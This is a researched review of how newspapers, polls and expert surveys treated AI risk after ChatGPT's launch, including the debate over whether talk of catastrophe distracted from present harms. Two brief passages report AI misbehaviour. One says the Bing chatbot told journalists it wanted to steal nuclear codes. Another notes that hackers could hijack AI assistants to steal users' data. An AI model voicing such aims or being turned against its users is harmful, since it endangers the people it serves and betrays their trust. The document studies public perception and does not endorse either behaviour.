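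Bruinsma and colleagues studied opinion pieces in leading Swedish newspapers up to October 2023. Of the 74 that were really about AI, 32 made no argument about risk, 31 dealt with a concrete risk in the present or near future, and 11 dealt with hypothetical or existential risks. Academics, none of them computer scientists, wrote eight of those 11, and one mathematician wrote four. No politician wrote any of them. Most of the increase after ChatGPT's launch came from pieces on present or near-term risks. The sample is small, and the researchers sorted risks by when the harm would happen, not by whether anyone intended it. Still, the results give little support to the idea that fear of extinction dominated the Swedish debate.

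Weaponised AI appears plainly in the 294 items that Yadlin and Marciano read from their three peak days. They identified two stories about politics, which they call fear of the machine and fear of the human. In the second, a malicious person uses the chatbot as a tool. That person is often Vladimir Putin, and the attack is usually propaganda. Hinton, for example, worried that authoritarian leaders would use automatic text to manipulate their electorates. Much of this material was quoted from Hinton, Altman and US senators. Some coverage also repeated older stories, as when *The Telegraph* reminded readers in May that the Bing chatbot had told journalists it wanted to steal nuclear codes.

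Two of those three days were busy because someone prominent was talking about the dangers of AI, so the items show what alarmed coverage contained but cannot be used to estimate its share of the year's coverage.

### Differences between newspapers and countries

Sanguinetti and Palomo (2024), in *An Alien in the Newsroom*, covered the same twelve months as Ryazanov and colleagues but included continental Europe. They collected 1,682 headlines from a national and a regional newspaper in each of five countries: Britain, France, Germany, Spain and the United States. The number of headlines rose from 273 in the six months before the launch to 1,409 in the six months after it. Negative headlines became more common, although positive ones still outnumbered them.

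The researchers also scored each headline for "AI anxiety". The overall score rose by 10.59 per cent, but it rose by 61.41 per cent in regional papers and fell by 6.82 per cent in national ones. *El País* was the only national paper whose score rose. Sanguinetti and Palomo suggest that regional newsrooms, several of which had barely covered AI before, were less well equipped to write about it calmly. The *Manchester Evening News*, for instance, published 27 times as many AI headlines after the launch.

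The score combines nine features, only one of which is whether the headline mentions a threat such as extinction or killing. The others include question marks, the future tense, verbs that make AI sound human, and how easy the headline is to read, so the score measures sensational writing more than fear of attack. The press should not be treated as a single body, since the same launch coincided with more excitable headlines in one group of papers and slightly calmer ones in another.

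*The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) compared 8,924 articles about AI with 4,000 about other subjects, all from 12 English-language outlets in North America, China, India and the Middle East. Two language models rated the tone of each article and summarised its moral. About 33 per cent of North American articles on AI were negative, compared with 13 to 15 per cent in the other regions. But about 41 per cent of North American articles on other subjects were negative.

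The American and Canadian papers were also 15.1 percentage points more likely to draw a cautionary moral from an AI story. The gap shrank to 5.0 points once the researchers allowed for differences in tone. They conclude that most of the caution comes from a general habit of gloomy reporting and only a little is specific to AI.

That may go too far. A story about AI fraud is negative because it is about fraud, so adjusting for tone removes part of what is in question. The comparison articles are also a problem. They were articles on other subjects that turned up in searches for "AI", yet under the printed instructions raters judge tone by how the story portrays AI, which makes little sense for these articles. The data also run from 2022 to September 2024 without separating the months before the launch. Even so, if the North American press had been exceptionally fearful of AI, one would expect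 its AI coverage to be more negative than the rest of its news, and it was not.

### Did ChatGPT cause a moral panic?

A moral panic is a short period in which public alarm grows out of proportion to the threat. Sociologists usually add that people broadly agree about the danger and become hostile towards the supposed culprit. Researchers have described such panics over earlier technologies, including the social network Myspace, and several commentators expected ChatGPT to be next. Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues (2025), in *The next media-fueled moral technology panic?*, tested whether it was by following both newspapers and their readers in the Netherlands.

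One study collected 2,056 articles about ChatGPT that Dutch news outlets published between January and October 2023. A program translated every sentence naming ChatGPT into English and rated its tone towards the chatbot as positive, neutral or negative. Media attention rose at first and then declined. The average tone showed no trend, and the share of negative sentences fell. In a growing panic, attention would have increased and the tone would have become more negative.

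The researchers also surveyed the same panel of Dutch adults four times. After quality checks, the first round, in January and February, had 1,212 respondents, and the last, in September and October, had 750. The proportion who had heard of ChatGPT rose from 56 to 88 per cent. Those who had heard of it rated whether it would make society worse or better, on a scale from 1 (worse) to 7 (better). Their average rating was 3.58 in the first round, 3.32 in March and April, 3.54 in the summer and 3.59 in the autumn.

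The spring dip came at about the time of GPT-4, the pause letter and Italy's block on ChatGPT, so it could be a brief reaction to the news. But it was only a quarter of a point, and the group answering had changed. Many people first heard of ChatGPT after the first round, and if they thought less of it than earlier respondents did, the average would fall without anyone changing their mind. Dubèl and colleagues report that views became slightly more positive over time. But their statistical model uses each person's previous answer to predict the next one, so it can start only with the spring answers, after the dip.

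The researchers estimated how much ChatGPT coverage each person had probably seen. They multiplied the number of days a week that a person read each outlet by the number of ChatGPT articles it had published in the previous four weeks, then added up the results. To estimate exposure to positive or negative coverage, they also multiplied each outlet's figure by its tone. People with more exposure were more likely to learn that ChatGPT existed. The model predicts that 54 per cent of people with fairly high exposure would do so by the next round, against 45 per cent of those with fairly low exposure. But exposure to negative coverage had no detectable effect on whether people expected ChatGPT to improve society, and exposure to strongly worded coverage did not change how large an effect they expected.

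These findings seem to contradict the English-language ones, but there are three ways both could be right. The most important is that the Dutch articles start in January 2023, a month after the launch. If the tone darkened in December and then stayed the same, a study that began in January would find no trend, while a comparison of the six months before and after the launch would find a darker tone afterwards. This difference in dates could produce the disagreement even if the Dutch and English-language press had behaved identically.

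The two teams also measured different things. Ryazanov's program would give a danger tag to a sentence such as "Experts warn that AI could destroy humanity", but that sentence would not affect the Dutch tone score because it does not name ChatGPT. A newspaper could therefore cover ChatGPT favourably and AI negatively in the same week.

Finally, Dutch journalism may have been calmer. Anxiety scores fell at *Le Monde* and the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung*, which makes this plausible, although neither paper is Dutch. Nobody has applied either team's method to the other's articles, so it is unclear how much each explanation contributes.

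The Dutch results are good evidence that no panic built up in the Netherlands during 2023. They cannot rule out a burst of alarm in December 2022, or a panic in Britain or the United States. Dubèl and colleagues offer several explanations for the lack of panic. ChatGPT seemed to threaten skilled workers more than children, who are the usual focus of panics about technology. Journalists and politicians may have learned to respond more calmly to new inventions. Or the panic may not have started yet. The researchers also note that they could not test whether news coverage drives a panic, because they found none.

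Calling the English-language coverage a panic would require further evidence that readers shared the alarm and that the alarm exceeded the danger. Article counts cannot show that readers were alarmed, because people may not read a frightening headline or may be unmoved by it. The Dutch panel comes closest to showing this, but it relied on people's usual reading habits and did not record which articles they opened. Whether the alarm exceeded the danger depends on what chatbots could do for an attacker.

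Counting articles also doesn't show what caused the rise in coverage. Google searches for ChatGPT rose at the same time, so editors may have been responding to readers' interest as much as creating it. Product launches, expert warnings and real cases of fraud all came within the same few months, and comparing averages from before and after November 2022 cannot separate their effects. The influence of coverage on governments is even harder to judge. Ryazanov and colleagues acknowledge that the subscription newspapers they left out may shape debate among decision-makers as much as popular sites do, or more.

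## What opinion surveys found

A few pollsters asked the same questions about AI before and after ChatGPT was released. Most survey questions were about AI in general or human extinction, and very few were about one person using AI to attack another. A rise in worry about AI is therefore not necessarily a rise in fear of weaponised AI.

### Worry about misuse before ChatGPT

MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government, and the polling firm Harris twice asked Americans about deliberate misuse of AI before ChatGPT's release. The second survey ended on 7 November 2022, about three weeks before the launch. In it, 78 per cent of 2,050 adults were very or somewhat concerned about AI "being used for malicious intent" (MITRE, 2023).

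It is unclear whether concern about malicious use of AI rose or fell between 2021 and 2022, because MITRE has published two figures for its first survey, which questioned 2,037 people in October 2021. A press release from MITRE (2022) puts concern at 75 per cent, which implies a small rise to 78 per cent in 2022. The slides from 2023 put it at 82 per cent, which implies a small fall, and the caption to the chart in MITRE's *Harris AI Poll* also describes Americans as less concerned than in 2021. On the slides, concern about all five listed dangers fell, by 4 points for malicious use and by 10 to 14 for the other four.

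MITRE does not explain why it has published two figures, 75 and 82 per cent, for concern about malicious use of AI in 2021. The later figure may leave out people who had no opinion. If they made up about 9 per cent of the sample, excluding them would raise 75 per cent to 82. It would also raise 72 per cent to 79, which matches the two figures MITRE has published for concern about a lack of transparency in AI. If MITRE excluded these people for 2021 but not for 2022, concern about malicious use actually rose slightly. It is therefore uncertain whether concern rose or fell, but whichever figures are used, at least three-quarters of Americans said they were concerned about malicious use before ChatGPT was released.

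That figure is high for a danger few people had experienced. The pollsters probably raised it by telling people that AI had "potential downsides" and then listing some. Someone who had never thought about malicious AI could reasonably answer "somewhat concerned". Malicious AI could also mean anything from spam to an attack on a power station.

MITRE's *Public Trust in AI Technology Declines Amid Release of Consumer AI Tools* (2023) reports that in a July 2023 survey by MITRE and Harris, 80 per cent of adults worried about AI in cyberattacks, 78 per cent about identity theft and 74 per cent about deceptive political advertisements. The announcement gives no new figure for worry about malicious intent in general, so the surveys do not show how much ChatGPT changed that worry. They do show that the share of Americans who considered current AI safe and secure fell from 48 per cent in November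 2022 to 39 per cent in July 2023.

### Questions that pollsters repeated

Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* points out that comparable long-term data on public opinion of AI is rare. Three sets of polls from before and after the launch come closest to measuring a change.

The Monmouth University Polling Institute asked Americans in April 2015 and again in late January 2023 how worried they were that intelligent machines "could eventually pose a threat to the existence of the human race". The share who were very or somewhat worried rose from 44 to 55 per cent, and the share who were very worried from 16 to 25 per cent. The second poll had 805 respondents and a margin of error of 5.7 points, but an 11-point rise is probably too large to be due to chance.

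The rise is hard to attribute to ChatGPT, because the two polls were nearly eight years apart and the chatbot had been available for only the last two months of that period. People who had heard a lot about recent AI developments were also about as worried as those who had heard little or nothing. Americans had not become more pessimistic about AI overall, with 42 per cent expecting it to do more harm than good in 2015 and 41 per cent in 2023.

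YouGov, a polling firm, has asked Britons several times to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction from a list. According to YouGov (2023), 5 per cent chose robots or AI in 2016, 7 per cent in February 2022 and 17 per cent in mid-2023. The firm published the last figure shortly after the Statement on AI Risk, when people may still have had headlines about extinction in mind.

More Britons named AI as a possible cause of human extinction in 2023 than in 2022. YouGov described it as the only cause to have gained, but nuclear war also seems to have risen, from 43 per cent in YouGov (2022) to 55 per cent in 2023. About one in ten Britons expected extinction in their own lifetime, no more than before.

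Demand for government planning had been growing for longer. In 2016, 27 per cent of Britons wanted the government to have contingency plans for threats from robots and AI. The share rose to 44 per cent in 2022 and 64 per cent in 2023, so almost half of the increase came before ChatGPT. When YouGov asked what first came to mind about AI, 17 per cent of Britons thought of its apocalyptic potential and 52 per cent thought of everyday effects, such as on jobs and society.

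Surveys by the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American research organisation, show the clearest change within the period. Pew asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Pew's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life* (2023) reports that the "more concerned" group grew from 38 per cent in December 2022 to 52 per cent in early August 2023. Pew's Alec Tyson told TechNewsWorld that this was a notable shift for eight months. The 2023 survey had 11,201 respondents from a panel that Pew recruits by drawing home addresses at random, which makes it stronger evidence than most polls of the time.

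The "more concerned" share rose from 31 to 47 per cent among people who had heard a lot about AI and from 39 to 58 per cent among those who had heard a little, so wider awareness of AI does not fully explain the growth in concern. The Dutch panel showed no comparable change in 2023, but its questions were about ChatGPT and society, not AI in daily life.

Pew's question cannot show what people were concerned about, because a translator worried about her income and a man worried about terrorists would give the same answer. Some of the concern was certainly about privacy, since 53 per cent of respondents thought AI was doing more to hurt than to help people keep their personal information private.

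### How wording changed the answers in spring 2023

In April and May 2023, three pollsters asked Americans about AI and the fate of humanity and got seemingly conflicting results. The Hill's *6 in 10 view AI as threat to humanity’s future* (2023) reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,415 adults in which 61 per cent saw such a threat. YouGov found that 46 per cent were concerned about AI ending the human race. The research organisation Rethink Priorities (2023) surveyed 2,444 adults online, adjusted the results to match the population, and estimated that 72 per cent worried about AI only a little or not at all.

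| Pollster | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reuters/Ipsos | Does AI threaten humanity's future? | 61% agreed, 22% disagreed, 17% were unsure |
| YouGov | How concerned are you that AI will end the human race? | 46% very or somewhat concerned |
| YouGov | How likely is AI to end the human race? (no time limit) | 44% very or somewhat likely |
| Rethink Priorities | How likely is AI to cause extinction within 50 years? | 22% moderately likely or more |
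| Rethink Priorities | How likely is AI to cause extinction within 10 years? | 9% moderately likely or more |
| Rethink Priorities | How much do you worry in daily life about AI's negative effects? | 72% a little or not at all |
| Rethink Priorities | Which of these is the most likely cause of human extinction? | 4% chose AI |

The Reuters/Ipsos question measures whether people accept a claim, which they can do without feeling anything about it or thinking the outcome likely. "Humanity's future" is also broader than survival, so someone who expected mass unemployment or the end of trustworthy news could agree. People also tend to agree with statements that pollsters read to them, which may have raised the figure further.

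YouGov asked specifically about extinction, but "concerned" is ambiguous. Rethink Priorities pointed out that respondents might take it to mean how probable extinction is, how bad it would be, or how anxious they feel about it. Almost everyone thinks human extinction would be bad, so if respondents meant the second, it is surprising that only 46 per cent were concerned.

YouGov polled people twice on whether they were concerned that AI could cause human extinction. The first poll, of 20,810 adults, mentioned the pause letter's "profound risks to society and humanity" before asking the question, and critics thought this might have frightened people. YouGov then ran a second poll of 1,000 people, which moved the question about a pause to later, listed AI beside eight other possible causes of extinction, and let people answer that extinction by AI was impossible. In both polls, 46 per cent of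 respondents were concerned.

The wording of the second poll probably inflated its figure of 46 per cent for concern about AI. Before naming any cause, YouGov asked how concerned people were about the human race ending, and 43 per cent were at least somewhat concerned. Yet 66 per cent were concerned about nuclear weapons ending it, which is inconsistent, because anyone concerned about nuclear extinction should be concerned about extinction. YouGov concluded that naming a cause makes people more likely to say they are concerned. AI came fifth of the nine causes, behind nuclear weapons, world war, pandemics and climate change, and 25 per cent of people were concerned about an alien invasion.

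Rethink Priorities asked how much adults worried about AI in everyday life, which is closer to what people usually mean by fear. It found that 28 per cent worried at least a fair amount, and fewer than 10 per cent worried a lot or more. It had no comparable figures for other subjects, so 28 per cent may be high or low for a public issue. The question also covered every negative effect of AI, including lost jobs, so worry about weaponised AI must have been lower.

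The 4 per cent figure comes from a question that made people pick the single most likely cause of human extinction, and 42 per cent picked nuclear war. A respondent who thought AI had a serious chance of ending humanity, but nuclear war a slightly greater one, would not be counted in the 4 per cent. The British figure of 17 per cent is higher because YouGov let Britons choose three causes.

One person could have contributed to all of these results. A teacher, for example, might agree that AI threatens humanity's future and be "somewhat concerned" that it might end the human race one day, but think this is unlikely within 50 years, consider nuclear war the greater danger, and rarely think about AI. She would count as alarmed in the first two polls and calm in the third.

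Results differ again when a survey asks for a number. Rethink Priorities (2024) describes an earlier survey in which Americans estimated the chance of extinction from AI by 2100. The most common answer was about 1 per cent, but the median was about 15 per cent. A newspaper could accurately report either that Americans typically saw almost no risk or that half of them put the risk at about 15 per cent or more.

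Polls differed most on AI's overall effect. In Monmouth's January poll, 9 per cent of Americans expected AI to do more good than harm. In Rethink Priorities' poll three months later, 48 per cent did. Opinion is very unlikely to have improved that much, since Pew's figures show concern growing that spring. Monmouth had described AI as computers "being able to think for themselves", which may have made respondents think of hostile machines, while Rethink Priorities let respondents choose from more levels of good and harm. Rethink Priorities was not sure that these differences explained the gap.

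Polls also disagreed about which age group was more worried. In Monmouth's poll, 61 per cent of people aged 55 and over were worried that AI could threaten human existence, compared with 46 per cent of those under 35. In YouGov's April poll, 60 per cent of adults under 30 were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30 per cent of those over 64. Monmouth interviewed people by telephone and YouGov online, but nobody has shown that this explains the difference.

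Americans' support for caution about AI in 2023 is better established than their level of fear, because support for a pause persisted when pollsters changed the wording. YouGov tested three versions of a question about a six-month pause in some AI development, one of which included critics' arguments, and support stayed between 57 and 61 per cent. Rethink Priorities used a more neutral version and estimated 51 per cent in favour and 25 per cent against.

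### A poll by campaigners, and the unfamiliar bioweapon

The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, a think tank, launched in August 2023 with a poll of 1,001 American voters that YouGov had carried out in July. Its announcement, *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches*, reports that 72 per cent of voters preferred to slow down AI development and 8 per cent preferred to speed it up, and that 76 per cent believed AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. The share who thought AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe is 86 per cent in the list of findings but 83 per cent near the top of the announcement.

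The institute campaigns for caution and said openly that it wanted to shape public opinion as well as measure it, and to use polls to press politicians to act. Its advocacy does not make the numbers false, since an established firm collected them, but it gave the institute reasons to choose questions that would produce large majorities. It is easy to agree that something "could eventually" happen. Monmouth described the threat in almost the same words but asked whether people were worried, and 55 per cent said they were. The institute also conceded that AI mattered less to voters than other political issues.

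None of these questions distinguished fear of people using AI to attack from fear of AI running out of control. Public First, a British research company, came closer to doing so in two surveys of about 2,000 UK adults each in August and September 2023. It gave people a list of specific AI risks and asked whether they had heard of concerns about each. Dupont (2023) reports in *AI Safety Paper* that fake photos and videos were the only listed risk that a majority knew about. Awareness of AI-made bioweapons was low, even though people only had to recognise the idea.

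Respondents then rated each risk from 0 to 10, first for how likely it was in the next 30 years and then for how dangerous it would be if it happened. Deepfakes scored highest for likelihood, followed closely by propaganda and mass surveillance. Bioweapons scored highest for danger. So the British public readily accepted that an AI-made bioweapon would be terrible once someone described it, but most people had not thought of it on their own. The survey took place nine months after ChatGPT's launch and two months before a summit at which such weapons would be a main subject.

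Open-ended answers showed the same pattern. Public First asked why an AI at least as intelligent as a human would be safe or dangerous, and many of the published replies describe machines taking over or deciding to eliminate us. Several mention the *Terminator* films. A few blame people, including one respondent who doubted that developers could resist those who wanted to weaponise the technology. Asking about human-level AI encouraged respondents to think about machines, but the replies still suggest that loss of control came to mind more easily than an attacker with a chatbot.

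Dupont's paper argues for strong government action on advanced AI, but some of its results show that voters were applying little pressure for it. When asked to pick three issues on which politicians should do more, only 4 per cent chose regulating new technologies such as AI, while half chose hospital waiting lists. Yet 48 per cent agreed with the Statement on AI Risk when they read it, and 12 per cent disagreed.

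### Opinion in 2025 and 2026

Concern about AI in the United States rose in 2023 and has stayed at about the same level since August of that year, even though AI systems have become far more capable. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) puts the share of people who are "more concerned than excited" at 51 per cent in 2024, 50 per cent in 2025 and 52 per cent in June 2026.

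The overall average held steady, but the share of adults under 30 who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 42 per cent in 2023 to 55 per cent by 2026. Jobs seem to be an important reason. Among all adults, 71 per cent now expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64 per cent in 2024.

Americans' concern that AI would end the human race fell and then recovered. In March 2025, 37 per cent were at least somewhat concerned, and by June 43 per cent were (YouGov, 2025). In the spring of 2026 the figure was 45 per cent, almost exactly the level of April 2023 (YouGov, 2026). In August 2025, YouGov (2025) asked Americans for up to three likely causes of human extinction, and 16 per cent included AI and 55 per cent included nuclear war, nearly the same as the British figures from 2023.

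Other measures have become more negative. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports a Quinnipiac poll in which 55 per cent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points in a year. In Britain, King's College London (2026) found that 41 per cent of people were afraid of AI. The Office for National Statistics (2026) found that 38 per cent of adults saw more risks than benefits in AI, while 13 per cent saw more benefits than risks.

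Far more voters still worry about AI than treat it as a political priority. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll of 3,008 American voters in which 27 per cent thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6 per cent named AI as one of their two most important issues. The "don't care" in the title is a little unfair, since people may care about a danger and still put the cost of living first.

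YouGov's 2026 survey also found that 44 per cent of Americans were very concerned about AI leading to harmful weapons, and another 28 per cent were somewhat concerned. For criminal activity, the figures were 39 and 30 per cent. Weapons ranked only twelfth among 15 possible harms by the share of people who were very concerned. Deepfakes came first (63 per cent), and propaganda, privacy, surveillance and lost jobs also ranked above weapons.

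### Where experts differ from the public

Experts ranked weapons higher than the public did. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 AI experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. The experts considered 24 risks and named the three that concerned them most for the next five years. "Weapons & cyberattacks" came first with 26.8 per cent, followed by concentration of power with 23.5 per cent and disinformation and influence with 22.1 per cent.

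Weapons and cyberattacks ranked first among the experts, although almost three-quarters of them left this risk out of their three choices. Its 26.8 per cent was about twice the 12.5 per cent each risk would have received if everyone had chosen at random. This result does not show that experts were less worried than the public, 44 per cent of whom were very concerned about weapons, because the public rated each harm separately and could be very concerned about all of them, while the experts had only three choices. The rankings are easier to compare, though the two lists also differ.

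Experts with relevant knowledge also estimated how much harm each risk would do by 2030. On average, they put the chance that AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks would cause a catastrophe at 21 per cent if governments and companies added no new safeguards, and at 12 per cent with practical, cost-effective ones. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or immense damage to something like democracy. The estimates therefore cover more than mass killing, since a very expensive cyberattack that killed nobody would qualify. The category also includes autonomous weapons, which have little to do with chatbots.

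Saeri and colleagues describe these figures as summaries of the experts' beliefs, not calibrated frequencies, and acknowledge that some biases may have inflated them. The experts were also assessing the systems of late 2025, so their answers cannot show that fear of GPT-4 in 2023 was justified.

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, surveyed people in the national security field between April and July 2026. In IST's *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026), 72 per cent of respondents ranked misuse by adversaries among the top three AI threats to the United States. IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* adds that 40 per cent saw at least a 5 per cent chance of AI causing a catastrophe that kills 10 million people or more by 2050. The gap between 72 per cent and 26.8 per cent may overstate the disagreement, because these respondents deal with adversaries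 professionally and "adversarial misuse" covers several of the 24 risks that Saeri and colleagues listed separately.

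## Whether talk of catastrophe distracted from present harms

During 2023, many researchers objected that warnings of AI catastrophe drew attention away from the harm AI was already doing, a claim known as the distraction hypothesis. They were objecting mainly to talk of extinction and loss of control. The objection applies less clearly to weaponised AI, because some of the critics thought people with bad intentions were a more serious problem than rogue machines.

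### The criticism in 2023

An early version of the argument that talk of catastrophe distracted from present harms followed Roose's conversation with the Bing chatbot. In *Misplaced fears of an ‘evil’ ChatGPT obscure the real harm being done* (2023), a Guardian columnist mocked the "moral panic" and complained that nobody was discussing the environmental impact of the computing that chatbots need.

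The pause letter prompted fuller criticism, some of it from people whose research the letter had cited. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as marking synthetic media. But they accused it of ignoring exploited workers, data taken without permission, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few companies. They also thought writing about "powerful digital minds" exaggerated what chatbots could do and moved the blame from the builders to the machine. Margaret Mitchell, one of the four who wrote the statement, told Reuters that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have" (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*).

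The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor responded to each of the letter's questions with a problem that already existed. In AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, they responded to the fear of machine-made propaganda by citing the news site CNET, which had drafted 77 financial articles with an automated tool and later found errors in 41. They responded to the fear of losing all jobs by citing the workers who were paid less than $2 an hour to filter toxic text for ChatGPT. On the fear of losing control of civilisation, they pointed out that hackers could hijack AI assistants to steal people's data.

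Narayanan and Kapoor therefore counted some threats from weaponised AI as speculative and others as real. They considered malicious propaganda speculative because writing it had never been the hard part and a chatbot does not help to distribute it. They considered attacks on AI assistants real because existing models were already vulnerable. Two months later, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) argued in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that whatever people feared from a rogue AI was more likely to come from a "rogue human" with an AI's help, and to come sooner.

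The critics claimed that frightening stories made readers care less about present harms, took time and money away from institutions that could address those harms, and benefited the companies that told them. Each claim needs its own evidence, and only the first has been tested directly in an experiment.

### What frightening headlines did to readers

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. The second, that May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Hoes and Gilardi registered their hypotheses in advance, so they could not choose them to fit the results.

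One group of participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another group read about present harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how significant they would be.

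The table shows how the catastrophe headlines changed the ratings. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses. With that many tests, a few results will look significant by chance, so the last column gives P values adjusted for this. Researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as significant.

| Rating | Experiment and scale | Change in points | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | First, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
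| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | Third, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | First, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | Third, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | Second, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
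| Likelihood of present harms | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | Second, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of present harms | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people somewhat more willing to believe that AI could cause a catastrophe. Six of the seven results for present harms were also increases, though only one was statistically significant after adjustment.

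The exception is the drop of 0.42 points in the second experiment, which narrowly missed statistical significance. If the drop were real, it would match the critics' prediction that bias or lost jobs would seem less important after a story about extinction. The third experiment did not reproduce it. Its unadjusted P value of 0.45 implies a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −0.2 to +0.4, which includes a small drop but excludes one of 0.42.

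Even after reading about catastrophe, participants rated present harms as more likely and AI as more capable of causing them. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is surprising if catastrophe includes the end of humanity. This suggests that some participants did not picture the catastrophe very literally.

These experiments are good, but they address a narrow question. Reading five headlines is unlike living through months of coverage, and even the control group had already lived through the warnings of 2023. Asking people to rate each risk separately also cannot show which risks they discuss and act on when their time is limited, which was the critics' concern. Some of the experiments asked participants to rank the risks or sign a petition, but Hoes and Gilardi base their conclusion on the ratings. They also define the existential story as one in which AI escapes human control,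 so their results may not apply to stories about terrorists using chatbots. Hoes states the conclusion modestly in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

Warnings of catastrophe may be too weak a message to displace concern about present harms. *From catastrophic to concrete*, a paper by the think tank CFG on how to mobilise the public, concludes that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting engagement, and that concern rises when people hear about nearer harms such as disruption to jobs.

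When Hoes and Gilardi's paper came out, Narayanan said publicly that he had been wrong about the distraction argument and had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He no longer believed the argument as applied to policy either. He thought campaigners for AI ethics and for AI safety had often benefited from each other's efforts, starting with President Biden's executive order of October 2023.

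### Summits, committees and grants

People can worry about catastrophe and present harms at the same time, but it is harder to cover both in a two-day meeting. An official may be as concerned about biased software as before and still spend the week preparing a session on bioweapons. Surveys of readers cannot detect this kind of distraction.

The clearest example is the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, whose organisers left bias and misinformation mainly to other forums. More than 100 civil society organisations protested in a letter to Prime Minister Rishi Sunak two days before it opened. According to Connected by Data's *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (2023), they complained that the summit had marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI. They also objected, in a passage quoted by the signatory UNI Global Union, that the meeting was "overly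 focused" on remote risks from systems built by the corporations that now wanted to shape the rules.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) defends the summit by comparing it to climate summits, which discuss global warming and leave air pollution and habitat loss to others. An international meeting should focus on dangers that no country can handle alone. But misinformation crosses borders too, so the comparison justifies only some of the organisers' omissions.

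American state governments had different priorities, and their AI committees wrote much less about catastrophe than researchers on AI risk did. Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, read the reports of all 18 state AI committees that had published one, nearly all of them between 2023 and 2025. Discrimination and toxic content came up in 61 per cent of the reports and misinformation in 44 per cent. Only 13 per cent, which would be two or three reports, mentioned cyberattacks, weapons or mass harm, and none discussed AI pursuing its own goals. In the research literature they used for comparison, the figures for these last two topics were 57 and 48 per cent.

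If anything drew attention away from present harms in the state reports, it was probably the promised benefits of AI. The committees discussed benefits in more depth than risks across the nine areas that the researchers compared, and 11 of the 18 gave economic growth as a reason for their work. They mentioned no risks in agriculture.

The evidence on the federal government is less clear. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) uses an AI model's classification of 684 federal documents, including proposals, from January 2020 to January 2026. Security, robustness and governance failures received more attention than most social and environmental risks. The documents seldom mentioned environmental damage or the devaluing of human work, as the critics might have predicted. But they also seldom mentioned the dangers of many AI systems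 interacting, one of the more speculative risks. The collection generally leaves out laws that are not specifically about AI, such as ordinary employment law. The paper also does not compare the years before and after ChatGPT, so its figures cannot show that one subject displaced another.

Funding is easier to trace, though the available figures cover only a few organisations. Gebru's organisation, the Distributed AI Research Institute, received $1 million over three years from the Ford Foundation in 2021 and $1.1 million over two years in August 2023. The foundation's support for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software, rose from $570,000 over five years to $1.33 million over three. The later grants came after the spring's warnings about extinction, so the warnings did not end funding for work on present harms. The two groups might have received more without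 the warnings, but nobody has shown that.

Every measure of institutional attention has the same problem. Interest in AI grew so fast in 2023 that present harms could get more attention in total but a smaller share of it. A fair test would compare similar institutions that heard more and less about catastrophe, or track one institution's agenda to see which items it dropped. Without such a test, the summit is evidence only that distraction can happen at a particular meeting, and the state reports are reason to doubt that it happened everywhere.

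### Whether companies gained from the alarm

Some critics argued that warnings of catastrophe work as marketing, because a product powerful enough to end the world seems worth buying. Narayanan and Kapoor called the pause letter "criti-hype", meaning criticism that advertises its target by exaggerating what it can do. In a June 2023 editorial excerpted by the AI Now Institute, the journal *Nature* argued that the image of an all-powerful machine encourages investment, weakens the case for regulating the industry and lets executives dominate the debate. *AI and the falling sky* (2024) likewise points to the conflicts of interest when technology leaders lead public debates on ethics.

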